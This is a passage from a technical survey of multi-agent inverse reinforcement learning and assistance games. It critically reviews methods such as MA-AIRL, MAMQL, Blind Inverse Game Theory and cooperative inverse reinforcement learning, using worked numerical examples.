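In a Markov game, even the pseudo-likelihood requires a sum over all possible courses of play. Yu and colleagues estimate this sum from the play of imitators with policies $q_i$. The result is again a discriminator for each player, but with a prescribed form:

$$D_i=\frac{\exp f_i(s,a,s')}{\exp f_i(s,a,s')+q_i(a^i\mid s)},\qquad f_i(s,a,s')=g_i(s,a)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

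Here $g_i$ is the reward estimate and $h_i$ is a potential function. The terms with $h_i$ are meant to absorb any potential-based shaping, so that $g_i$ is closer to the true reward.

The imitators start from policies fitted by behavioural cloning. They play the game, and the algorithm adjusts each player's $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that $D_i$ better separates the imitator's play from the expert's. It then improves each policy by reinforcement learning, using as reward either $g_i$ or

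$$\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)=f_i-\log q_i.$$

The new policies play again, and the cycle repeats until the policies stop changing.

When the imitators match the experts, $D_i$ is again 1/2, but the observer can now keep $f_i$, which shows how strongly the player prefers each action. This is because $D_i$ can equal 1/2 only if $f_i=\log q_i(a^i\mid s)$.

However, $\log q_i(a^i\mid s)$ doesn't involve the other players' actions, so in a one-shot game the learned reward can't depend on them either. For the hunters at the logit equilibrium, $f_i$ would be 2.76 higher for stag than for hare, whatever the partner did. The algorithm as printed also gives $g_i$ only the player's own action. In longer games, the other players can still affect the reward through the state. The split between $g_i$ and $h_i$ isn't guaranteed to remove shaping, because $h_i=0$ and $g_i=\log q_i$ also fits perfectly.

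Yu and colleagues fix the inverse temperature at 1 and say that this loses no generality. This is right for one player, because it only fixes the scale of the rewards. But when players are unequally noisy, their inferred rewards are on different scales. An observer who assumed a value of 1 for both hunters, when the true values were 0.5 and 1, would infer payoffs for hunter 1 at half their true size and might think that it cared less about the hunt. The next section covers methods that estimate the noise level.

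### How well the learned rewards matched the true ones

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in three particle worlds. In cooperative navigation, three players have to cover three landmarks. Cooperative communication is the game with the speaker and the listener. In keep-away, one player tries to reach a particular landmark while an adversary, who doesn't know which one, tries to stop that player. The observer had 200 episodes of 50 steps each, recorded from experts trained on the true rewards, and didn't know which games were cooperative.

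In navigation, MA-AIRL closed 99% of the gap in return between random and expert play, and the method of Song and colleagues closed 97%. In communication, both methods closed more than 99.9% of the gap. In keep-away, the expert player averaged a return of −6.80 against the expert adversary and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's copy of that adversary. If this difference is real (the reported spread between training runs was about 0.3), the expert adversary wasn't playing a best response.

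The table gives the correlations that *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports between learned and true rewards. Linear correlation compares the sizes of the rewards, and rank correlation compares only their order. The keep-away figures are averages over the two players.

| Game | Imitation, linear | MA-AIRL, linear | Imitation, rank | MA-AIRL, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
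| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL did better in every game. In navigation, its linear correlation stayed high, while the imitation method's started high and fell sharply during training, as one would expect if that method's discriminators were losing their ability to tell imitators from experts.

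A learned reward can correlate highly with the true one in the training game and still be wrong with other partners. The reward that gives a hunter 1 for stag and 0 for hare fails when the partner changes. Yet when two hunters play at the logit equilibrium, its linear correlation with the true reward is 0.69, about the same as MA-AIRL achieved in keep-away. Yu and colleagues tested the learned policies against experts, but they didn't use the learned rewards to train players for new partners.

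### Two later methods

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, returned to small games in which they could compute the equilibrium itself. In an affine Markov game, each player moves through its own states, and the others can't affect its transitions. They affect only its reward,

$$R^i=b^i+\sum_j C^{ij}y^j,$$

where $y^j$ lists how often player $j$ takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The vector $b^i$ describes what player $i$ wants for its own sake, and the matrices $C^{ij}$ describe how the players' behaviour affects its reward. At a soft-Bellman equilibrium, every player chooses noisily with an inverse temperature of 1, given the rewards that result from everyone's behaviour.

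An equilibrium exists if the matrix $C^{ii}$ is negative semidefinite for every player, meaning that a player's reward for a pattern of behaviour doesn't grow as the player repeats it. The equilibrium is unique if the combined matrix $C+C^{\top}$ is also negative semidefinite. Zero-sum interactions satisfy the uniqueness condition because the players' effects on each other cancel. The Stag Hunt doesn't, because each hunter's choice makes the same choice more attractive to the other.

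To infer the rewards, the algorithm computes the equilibrium for its current guess, compares the resulting frequencies with the observed ones, and adjusts $b$ and $C$ to reduce the squared difference. Chen and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with two predators and one prey, using 100 recorded episodes of six steps. The final squared difference was below 1, compared with an average above 590 for the same method without the matrices $C^{ij}$.

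Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the observer has to model the interaction. But a reward of $b^i=\log\pi^i(a\mid s)$, with no interaction, reproduces any policy that gives every action some probability. The simpler method could therefore have fitted the data too, unless the limits on $b$ prevented it. It probably failed because its search got stuck. Chen and colleagues also compare only behaviour and don't check the inferred rewards against the true ones. They used trained policies as players and say the method still needs testing on human data.

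Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, kept the neural networks but dropped the discriminators. Their method, MAMQL, learns each player's action values averaged over the other players' actions. In a logit equilibrium, a player's choices depend only on these averages. This leaves a single-agent problem for each player, for which an earlier method, IQ-Learn, provided a simple training objective. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the averaged action value gives the player's averaged reward.

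The experiments used three games. In Gems, two players collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems for 6 points if both stand on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the third game, four drivers cross a junction, with 2 points for arriving and −4 for a collision. The table gives average returns for each player in Gems and for all players together in the other two games.

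| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn for each player separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MA-AIRL did worse than behavioural cloning in two of the games and no better in the third, so its success in the particle worlds doesn't seem to carry over to these games. However, Haynam and colleagues ran and tuned all the methods themselves, and the original developers might have got better results from their own methods. In Gems, players trained by joint-action IQ-Learn went only for purple gems, while MAMQL's players also picked up their own gems on the way.

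Many sets of joint-action payoffs fit the averaged rewards, so MAMQL uses a penalty term to choose among them. The mean squared error of its learned rewards, compared with the true ones, was still 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. This comparison again used play from the training game, and the experts were simulated. Haynam and colleagues warn that people may have biases that this kind of noisy choice can't describe.

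### Pedestrians at a campus junction

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) applies the noisy-choice assumption to people. Each pedestrian has an objective that depends on three features: the distance to their goal, the distance to other people, and the effort of changing course. The observer infers a separate set of weights on these features for each pedestrian, since one may be in a hurry and another want more space. The algorithm simulates everyone walking under the current weights and compares the average features with those of the recorded paths. It then adjusts one pedestrian's weights at a time until the averages match.

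An earlier method by Mehr and colleagues could compute the noisy policies if the costs were quadratic and the observer knew how each person's movement responds to their choices. Chandra and colleagues don't know this for pedestrians, so they assume that everyone walks at constant velocity. The costs along nearly straight paths then have almost no curvature. The algorithm obtains the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a pedestrian's random movements by inverting a matrix of these curvatures, and the result may not be a valid covariance matrix. They repair it by adding to its diagonal:

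$$\tilde\Sigma=\Sigma+g\big(\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)\big)\,I.$$

They call this a trade-off between tractability and rationality and say it makes the pedestrians' actions less random. That seems backwards, because adding positive numbers to the diagonal increases the variance. They chose the function $g$ by trial and leave open how much the change affects the pedestrians' behaviour. The noise level in this study therefore depends on both how people walked and what made the computation work.

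The new data come from a laser scanner at a busy campus junction. After processing, Chandra and colleagues had 20 recorded paths, five in each of four directions. They combined paths from three directions at a time, which gave four groups of $5^3=125$ scenes, or 500 in total. Unless all these people crossed at the same time, many scenes contain pedestrians who never met and so couldn't have reacted to each other. If the split into training and test data was made by scene, most of the test paths also appeared in training.

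On these scenes, the predicted positions were off by 0.26 metres on average and by 0.60 metres at the end of the path. A single-agent method that gives everyone the same cost function had errors of 0.40 and 0.80 metres. The first pair of errors is only 35% and 25% lower than the second, although the abstract claims more than a twofold improvement over the single-agent method on this dataset. The best deep-learning predictor tested had errors of 0.29 and 0.69 metres.

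On ETH/UCY, a standard collection of sparser pedestrian recordings, the new method had average errors of 0.23 and 0.39 metres, compared with 0.50 and 1.11 for the single-agent method. Expert-Goals, a deep-learning predictor that doesn't infer anyone's costs, had errors of 0.21 and 0.41 metres. Because it predicted where people would walk about equally well without inferring what they want, accurate predictions are only weak evidence that the inferred weights are right.

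## Zero-sum games in which the players' noise level is unknown

Yu and colleagues set every player's inverse temperature to 1, and Chandra and colleagues adjusted the pedestrians' noise until the computation worked. Such choices affect the inferred payoffs. This is easiest to see in two-player zero-sum games, where noisy players have only one equilibrium and a single payoff table describes what both want.

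### Why noise helps

The soccer attacker from earlier can shoot or dribble, and the defender can block or tackle. In their payoff table, dribbling past a defender who guessed wrong is worth 0.2 more than shooting past one, and a defender who guesses right lowers the chance of a goal by 0.4 in either case. Suppose the observer knows that the table has this form but doesn't know the two numbers, $x$ (the advantage of dribbling) and $y$ (the value of guessing right).

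Let the attacker shoot with probability $p$ and the defender block with probability $q$. Shooting instead of dribbling then raises the attacker's expected payoff by $-x-y(2q-1)$, and blocking instead of tackling lowers it by $y(2p-1)$. Both expressions are zero in the exact equilibrium, where $p=1/2$ and $q=1/4$, so, as before, the observer learns only that $x=y/2$, not the size or sign of either number.

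Now suppose that both players choose noisily with an inverse temperature of 5. At the logit equilibrium, $p=0.375$ and $q=0.378$. The log-odds of each choice equal the inverse temperature times its expected advantage, so

$$-x-y(2q-1)=\frac15\log\frac{0.375}{0.625}=-0.102,\qquad y(2p-1)=\frac15\log\frac{0.378}{0.622}=-0.100.$$

The solution is $y=0.40$ and $x=0.20$, the true values. Payoffs of zero and payoffs with the signs reversed no longer fit.

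However, noise helps in estimating $y$ only when it is moderate. With 1,000 observed attacks, the standard error of $y$ is about 18% of its true value. At an inverse temperature of 50, the players are close to the exact equilibrium, $2p-1$ is only about −0.05, and the standard error rises to about 60%. At an inverse temperature of 0.5, they choose almost at random, and the standard error is several times larger than $y$ itself.

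### The rank condition

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, turned this calculation into a general method. They describe each pair of actions by a list of $d$ known features $\phi(a,b)$ and assume that player 1's payoff is $\phi(a,b)\cdot\theta$, with unknown weights $\theta$. Comparing every action with the player's first action gives

$$\sum_b\nu(b)\,[\phi(a,b)-\phi(1,b)]\cdot\theta=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},$$

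$$\sum_a\mu(a)\,[\phi(a,b)-\phi(a,1)]\cdot\theta=-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, these are $m+n-2$ linear equations in $d$ weights. The weights are unique exactly when $d$ of the equations are independent (the rank condition). With ten actions each, there are 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the observer needs either features that describe the payoffs with at most 18 weights or records of play against varied opponents.

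In practice, the observer replaces $\mu$ and $\nu$ with recorded frequencies and solves the equations by least squares. The bound on the squared error of the payoff table shrinks like $1/N$ with $N$ observations and grows roughly like $m^2+n^2$. The record has to contain every action, because the logarithm of a zero frequency is infinite.

When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues keep all the weights that nearly satisfy the equations:

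$$\hat\Theta=\big\{\theta:\ \|\hat X\theta-\hat z\|^2\le\kappa,\ \ \|\theta\|^2\le M\big\}.$$

Here $\hat X$ contains the estimated coefficients, $\hat z$ contains the estimated right-hand sides, and $M$ is a limit on the size of the weights, without which the set of solutions would be unbounded. If $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/N$, this confidence set converges to the true feasible set. The value of $\kappa$ in the proof depends on the true probability of the rarest action, which the observer doesn't know. The simulations used $\kappa = 1{,}000/N$.

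The simulated players had an inverse temperature of 0.5, and the observer saw between a thousand and a million rounds. In the first game, one player had four actions and the other had six, and the payoffs had two weights, 0.8 and −0.6. The errors fell at close to the predicted rate of $1/\sqrt N$. In the second game, with six actions each and six weights, the observer had ten equations, but too few of them were independent. The estimated payoffs didn't converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them converged to the true equilibrium.

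### From payoffs to rewards in a Markov game

In a Markov game, the same equations hold in every state, with action values in place of payoffs. Liao and colleagues consider games with a fixed number of steps. For each step, they estimate the action values, calculate the value of each state, and estimate the transition probabilities by regression. They then recover the reward by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from the action value.

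Potential shaping adds the same number to all action values in a state, which doesn't change anyone's choices. The reward can therefore be unique only if the features can't express such a change. But Liao and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Since these probabilities add to 1, some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and every pair of actions. Adding a multiple of this sum to the action values leaves the play unchanged, so the rank condition can't hold in a Markov game under the paper's assumptions. The results about confidence sets don't depend on the rank condition.

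The experiment tests the method on a game with four states, five actions per player and six steps. The policy error measures how far the equilibrium under the estimated rewards is from the true equilibrium.

| Sample size | Reward error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times the data, errors should fall by a factor of about 3.2. The policy error fell by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7 and seems to be levelling off. Liao and colleagues read the results as confirming that the method is statistically consistent, but the same pattern would appear if the data couldn't determine the reward.

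### Payoff scale and inverse temperature

So far the observer has known the inverse temperature. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 and the player's inverse temperature is 2. The player chooses the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. The probability is the same if the gap is 2 and the inverse temperature is 1. Choices depend only on $\beta\theta$, the product of the inverse temperature and the payoffs, so the observer can't distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake.

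Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the payoffs and the noise level together. Their method first finds $\hat w$, a least-squares estimate of the product $\beta\theta$, which doesn't require knowing either factor. To separate the factors, the observer must know the length of the weight vector, $\|\theta\|=C$. Then

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\|\hat w\|}{C},\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{\hat w}{\hat\beta}.$$

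In the soccer example, $\hat w$ would be $(1,2)$, which has length 2.24. An observer who knows that the true length is 0.447 gets the correct inverse temperature of 5. An observer who assumes a length of 1 gets an inverse temperature of 2.24, with $x=0.45$ and $y=0.89$.

Given $C$, the answer is unique if the rank condition holds and the players aren't choosing uniformly at random. Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in the weights and in the temperature, $1/\beta$, shrink at the rate $\sqrt{(m+n)/N}$. The constants in the bound grow when some action is very rare or the players are very noisy.

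They checked this on random games with ten actions per player, five features and an inverse temperature of 0.5. Both errors fell almost exactly as $1/\sqrt N$. The table compares their method with that of Liao and colleagues after 10,000 observations. The latter needs an assumed inverse temperature. The true weight vector has length 1.

| Method | Inverse temperature | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
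| Virk and colleagues | Estimated | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 (too high) | 0.503 |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.25 (too low) | 1.045 |

The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming an inverse temperature of 1 halves every weight, for an error of about 0.5, and assuming 0.25 doubles every weight, for an error of about 1. The relative sizes of the weights come from the same least-squares calculation in all four rows. The new method did slightly better than the old one did with the correct inverse temperature, probably because the new method was also given the length of the weight vector.

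Virk and colleagues ran similar tests on Markov games with eight states. The errors again fell at about the predicted rate, and estimating the transition probabilities from data made little difference. These tests favoured the method in two ways. First, the simulation sampled every state equally often, whereas real players may rarely visit some states. Second, the features were random numbers, which almost certainly can't express potential shaping.

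### Is the normalisation knowledge or convention?

An observer is unlikely to know the length of the weight vector without knowing the weights. The length also depends on the units of the features, since measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes its weight a hundred times smaller. In a Markov game, Virk and colleagues fix the length of the weights for the action values, which depend on the transition probabilities and both players' policies as well as on the rewards. In most of their experiments the length is 1 because they generated the weights that way, but for real players, setting it to 1 would normally be a convention.

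The convention is harmless if the observer only wants to predict play in the same game or compare one feature with another. In a further test, Virk and colleagues gave the method a length that was wrong by a factor of 0.1 to 10. The relative sizes of the weights remained accurate, and the temperature estimate was wrong by the same factor as the length.

Setting the length to 1 can mislead an observer who compares games. Suppose every goal starts to count double and the soccer players' inverse temperature stays at 5. An observer who sets the length to 1 before and after the change would wrongly report that the payoffs had stayed the same and the players had become less noisy. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to measure at least one payoff difference separately. For example, if the players care only about goals, the observer can find $y$, and hence the inverse temperature, by counting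 how often shots go in against blocking and tackling defenders.

The method must also assume that the inverse temperature $\beta$ is positive. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $\theta$ leaves their product unchanged, so without this assumption the data would fit equally well with an attacker who wants to miss but tends to choose the worse action for doing so.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

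*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that some such assumption is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single person and use the term "planner" for the rule that turns the person's reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

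Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is consistent with the policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an assistant does to help this person, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward.

Preferring simple explanations does little to solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour are enough to compute the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy needs only a few extra instructions to produce each of the following explanations, so they are all close to the minimum complexity.

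| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | Nothing (every reward is zero) |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in $\pi$, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in $\pi$, 0 for any other |

If the true explanation of a person's behavior is a planner $p$ with reward $R$, then the opposite planner $-p$, defined by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, produces the same policy with reward $-R$. Describing this second pair takes only a few more instructions, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the person is pursuing a goal imperfectly or pursuing its opposite very badly. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because both explanations can predict the same behavior there too.

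Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that any explanation that matches our judgements about human biases is more complex than the degenerate ones in the table. This is less convincing, because if the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by representing their goals and their way of planning, the true explanation, like the degenerate ones, is hardly longer than the policy. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the claim is false in some contrived languages. Their argument doesn't need the claim, though, because simplicity can't identify the true explanation if the degenerate ones are equally simple.

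*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two, draws a comparison with physical theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either works for prediction. But someone who wants to help a person needs to know which goal the person has, because helping with a goal and helping with its opposite require different actions.

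### Which assumptions break the tie

Fairly modest assumptions about people rule out these alternatives. The opposite explanation fails if people choose better actions more often than worse ones, which is what a positive inverse temperature means in the soccer game. The planner that ignores rewards fails if the observer can also watch people in some tasks where the reward is known, because it predicts that changing the reward won't affect behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that learns the planner from similar assumptions. They also note that people often agree about when someone is irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions of this kind.

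None of this refutes their theorem. The observer still can't deduce the assumptions from behaviour alone, and a task with a known reward is useful only if someone has already established what people want in it. But the theorem allows any planner, including ones nobody would seriously propose for a human. It shows that the observer needs an assumption about how people choose, and leaves open how accurate that assumption has to be.

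### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a single agent's behaviour can depart from the standard models, which include optimal and noisily rational choice, before the observer draws false conclusions about the agent's reward.

If the observer assumes the wrong inverse temperature, the inferred reward is only rescaled, so the observer still ranks all policies correctly. An observer who wrongly assumes logit noise will still find the optimal policy for that environment if the person's most frequent action in every state is the best one, although the inferred sizes of the payoff differences may be wrong.

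Other departures are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the behavioural model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. One parameter they consider is the discount factor. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can have a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth 2 after 20 steps. The later prize is worth only $2\times0.9^{20}=0.24$ at the time of choosing. An observer who knows the inverse temperature and the value of the early prize can work out the 0.24 from the choice frequencies. But if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95, the later prize appears to be worth $0.24/0.95^{20}=0.68$. The observer would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the early prize even when there is no wait.

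The observer can also have the wrong features. Virk and colleagues tested their method with one of the five features missing. The estimated weights came closer to the best available weights for the remaining four features as the data increased, and the predicted policies stayed fairly close to the true ones. This is only weak evidence that the four weights were close to their true values, because the best available weights may differ from those values to compensate for the missing feature.

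Both zero-sum methods also assume that the two players are equally noisy. Suppose the soccer attacker's inverse temperature is 5 and the defender's is 10. The attacker then shoots 41.5% of the time and the defender blocks 33.6% of the time. An observer who assumes 5 for both players would infer $y=0.80$ and $x=0.33$. Fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't correct this, because the inferred ratio of $x$ to $y$ is 0.41 instead of 0.5. With two actions each, the equations still have an exact solution, so the observer can't detect the mistake. If the players had more actions and the payoffs still had only two weights, the equations would usually be inconsistent, and the observer could tell that the model was wrong.

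## A person and an assistant who share one reward

So far the players have ignored the observer. Someone who wants the observer's help has a reason to act differently, because the observer can help more if it knows what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward, which only the person knows at the start. Later papers mostly call it an assistance game.

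The reward is always the person's. A robot that watches someone in the morning could infer a reward for drinking coffee, but it should then bring that person coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

### The game and its hidden state

An assistance game is a Markov game in which both players receive the same reward $R(s,a,b;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the person's action, $b$ is the assistant's, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The first state and $\theta$ come from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees $\theta$. Both players then see every state and action. The assistant can't condition its policy on the rewards, so its only evidence about $\theta$ is the person's behaviour.

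Finding the best joint policy for a team whose members have private information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. An imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see can direct the play. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that names an action for every possible $\theta$. The person looks up the true $\theta$ and acts, and the coordinator updates its probabilities for $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem with a hidden state, and it has $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states. The assistant can therefore play optimally while remembering only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$.

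The coordinator has many rules to choose from, though. If the person has five actions and $\theta$ has ten possible values, there are $5^{10}$ rules, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

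### Why an expert demonstration can be the wrong one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

A person working alone would make two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Suppose the assistant expects this. If it sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. The table shows what happens when $\theta=0.49$.

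| Person makes | Value | Assistant makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 to tell the assistant that the two items are worth about the same, and gains more than 4. For any $\theta$ below 0.5, making only staples leads to a total reward of $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each leads to 51, so making one of each is better when $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is $51/92$. An assistant that expects this behaviour still responds the same way, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

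The example shows that acting as an expert can be suboptimal, though teaching adds only 0.27 to a total of 69, averaged over all values of $\theta$. The assistant learns only which of three intervals contains $\theta$, but that is nearly all it needs to choose among its three actions, so it can assist without fully identifying the reward.

In a larger experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a grid with several centres of positive or negative reward. The person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random place and acted alone. The robot knew where the centres were but not how much each was worth. It inferred this with a standard method that assumes noisy choice. The simulated person either maximised reward during the demonstration or followed a path $\tau$ that maximised

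$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-\eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ measures how much time the path spends near each centre, $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect to see if $\theta$ were true, and $\eta$ sets how much the person cares about teaching.

In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching path visited both good areas. Over 500 random rewards, with either three or ten centres, teaching led to significantly lower regret than expert demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. A robot that assumes the person chooses perfectly expects the same path for many different rewards, so the person can't show it which reward is the true one. The person in this experiment was a program that knew how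 the robot would interpret its path, and real users often won't know this.

### Actions as signals

When the observed player knows about the observer, the observer needs to assume something about whether that player is teaching, as well as how rational they are. For example, if a person makes one paperclip and one staple, the observer should infer that the person values the two exactly equally if they are acting as if alone, but only roughly equally if they are teaching.

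Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combine the two assumptions. Let $p$ be the assistant's current probabilities for $\theta$. The person sees the assistant's action $b$ and chooses $a$ noisily, and the assistant then updates $p$:

$$\pi(a\mid s,p,b;\theta)\propto\exp\big(\beta Q(s,p,a,b;\theta)\big),\qquad p'(\theta)\propto\pi(a\mid s,p,b;\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

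The action value $Q$ includes the help the person will receive later, which depends on $p'$. But $p'$ depends on how the person chooses, and therefore on $Q$. The solution is a pair of policies: a pedagogic one, in which the person teaches, and a pragmatic one, in which the assistant interprets the person's actions as teaching. Fisac and colleagues compute this pair backwards from the last step.

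The method was tested in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the robot expects salad, but the person wants soup and so waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if it already knew the goal, so it doesn't recognize the wait as a signal. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four recipes and an inverse temperature of 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard approach. At an inverse temperature of 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because a person who acts that randomly can't signal much. Every simulated person followed the model assumed by either the pragmatic robot or the literal one, so the test doesn't show what happens when the robot has the wrong model.

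There can also be several such equilibria, as in the doorway problem, even though both players now want exactly the same thing. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Matching colours is the obvious convention, but the opposite works equally well if both players expect it. If they expect different conventions, the robot always brings the wrong object.

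### When person and assistant hold different conventions

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example that shows both the benefit and the risk of pragmatic interpretation. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person moving first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

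Suppose the robot initially gives shape A a probability of 20%. If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. The probability of A rises to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13,$$

so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot is certain that the shape is B. The person therefore has no way to get shape A. A pragmatic robot assumes that someone who wanted B would have made this clear by starting on top, so it interprets a block at the side as a request for A.

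The chance of success depends on what both players assume. If 20% of people really want A, it works out as follows.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a literal robot with a teaching person always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching. In both pairs, the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. The proof compares each pair with a literal robot and a person who acts as if alone. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for that person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help. If the person teaches the literal robot instead of ignoring it, the pair does at least as well.

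Milli and Dragan also used recordings of 60 people moving through grids in which each tile colour was either safe or lost the player points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path. Even for these participants, the literal method inferred the reward slightly more often than the pragmatic one, although the difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan found some support for their suggestion that people differ in how much they teach, but estimating this for each person didn't improve the pragmatic method. A model that predicts people's actions better doesn't necessarily lead to better inferences about their goals.

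Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. This is a good argument in the block game if the robot's initial probabilities are wrong. If everyone actually wants shape A, the literal robot always fails and the pragmatic one always succeeds, even with people who act as if they were alone. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover this case, because a robot with the wrong initial probabilities isn't choosing a best response.

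However, the signal in the block game is fragile. The robot expects B anyway, so someone who wants B will almost certainly get it with either first move. Starting on top is better only because the person allows for mistakes by the robot. It is worth 0.44 points more, out of 2, if the person expects the robot to choose with an inverse temperature of 1, but only 0.0025 more at an inverse temperature of 10. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their result for perfectly rational people, who would act even on a difference that small.

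### From two goals to 10^400

The oldest objection to assistance games is that solving them takes too much computation. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem by identifying games in which the person can signal any goal without losing reward. One round of reasoning about the other player then gives an optimal solution, in time proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of actions. Most real tasks probably don't have this property.

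*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) finds an approximate solution to a much larger game. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types. The assistant can't see the plan. Each correct change adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

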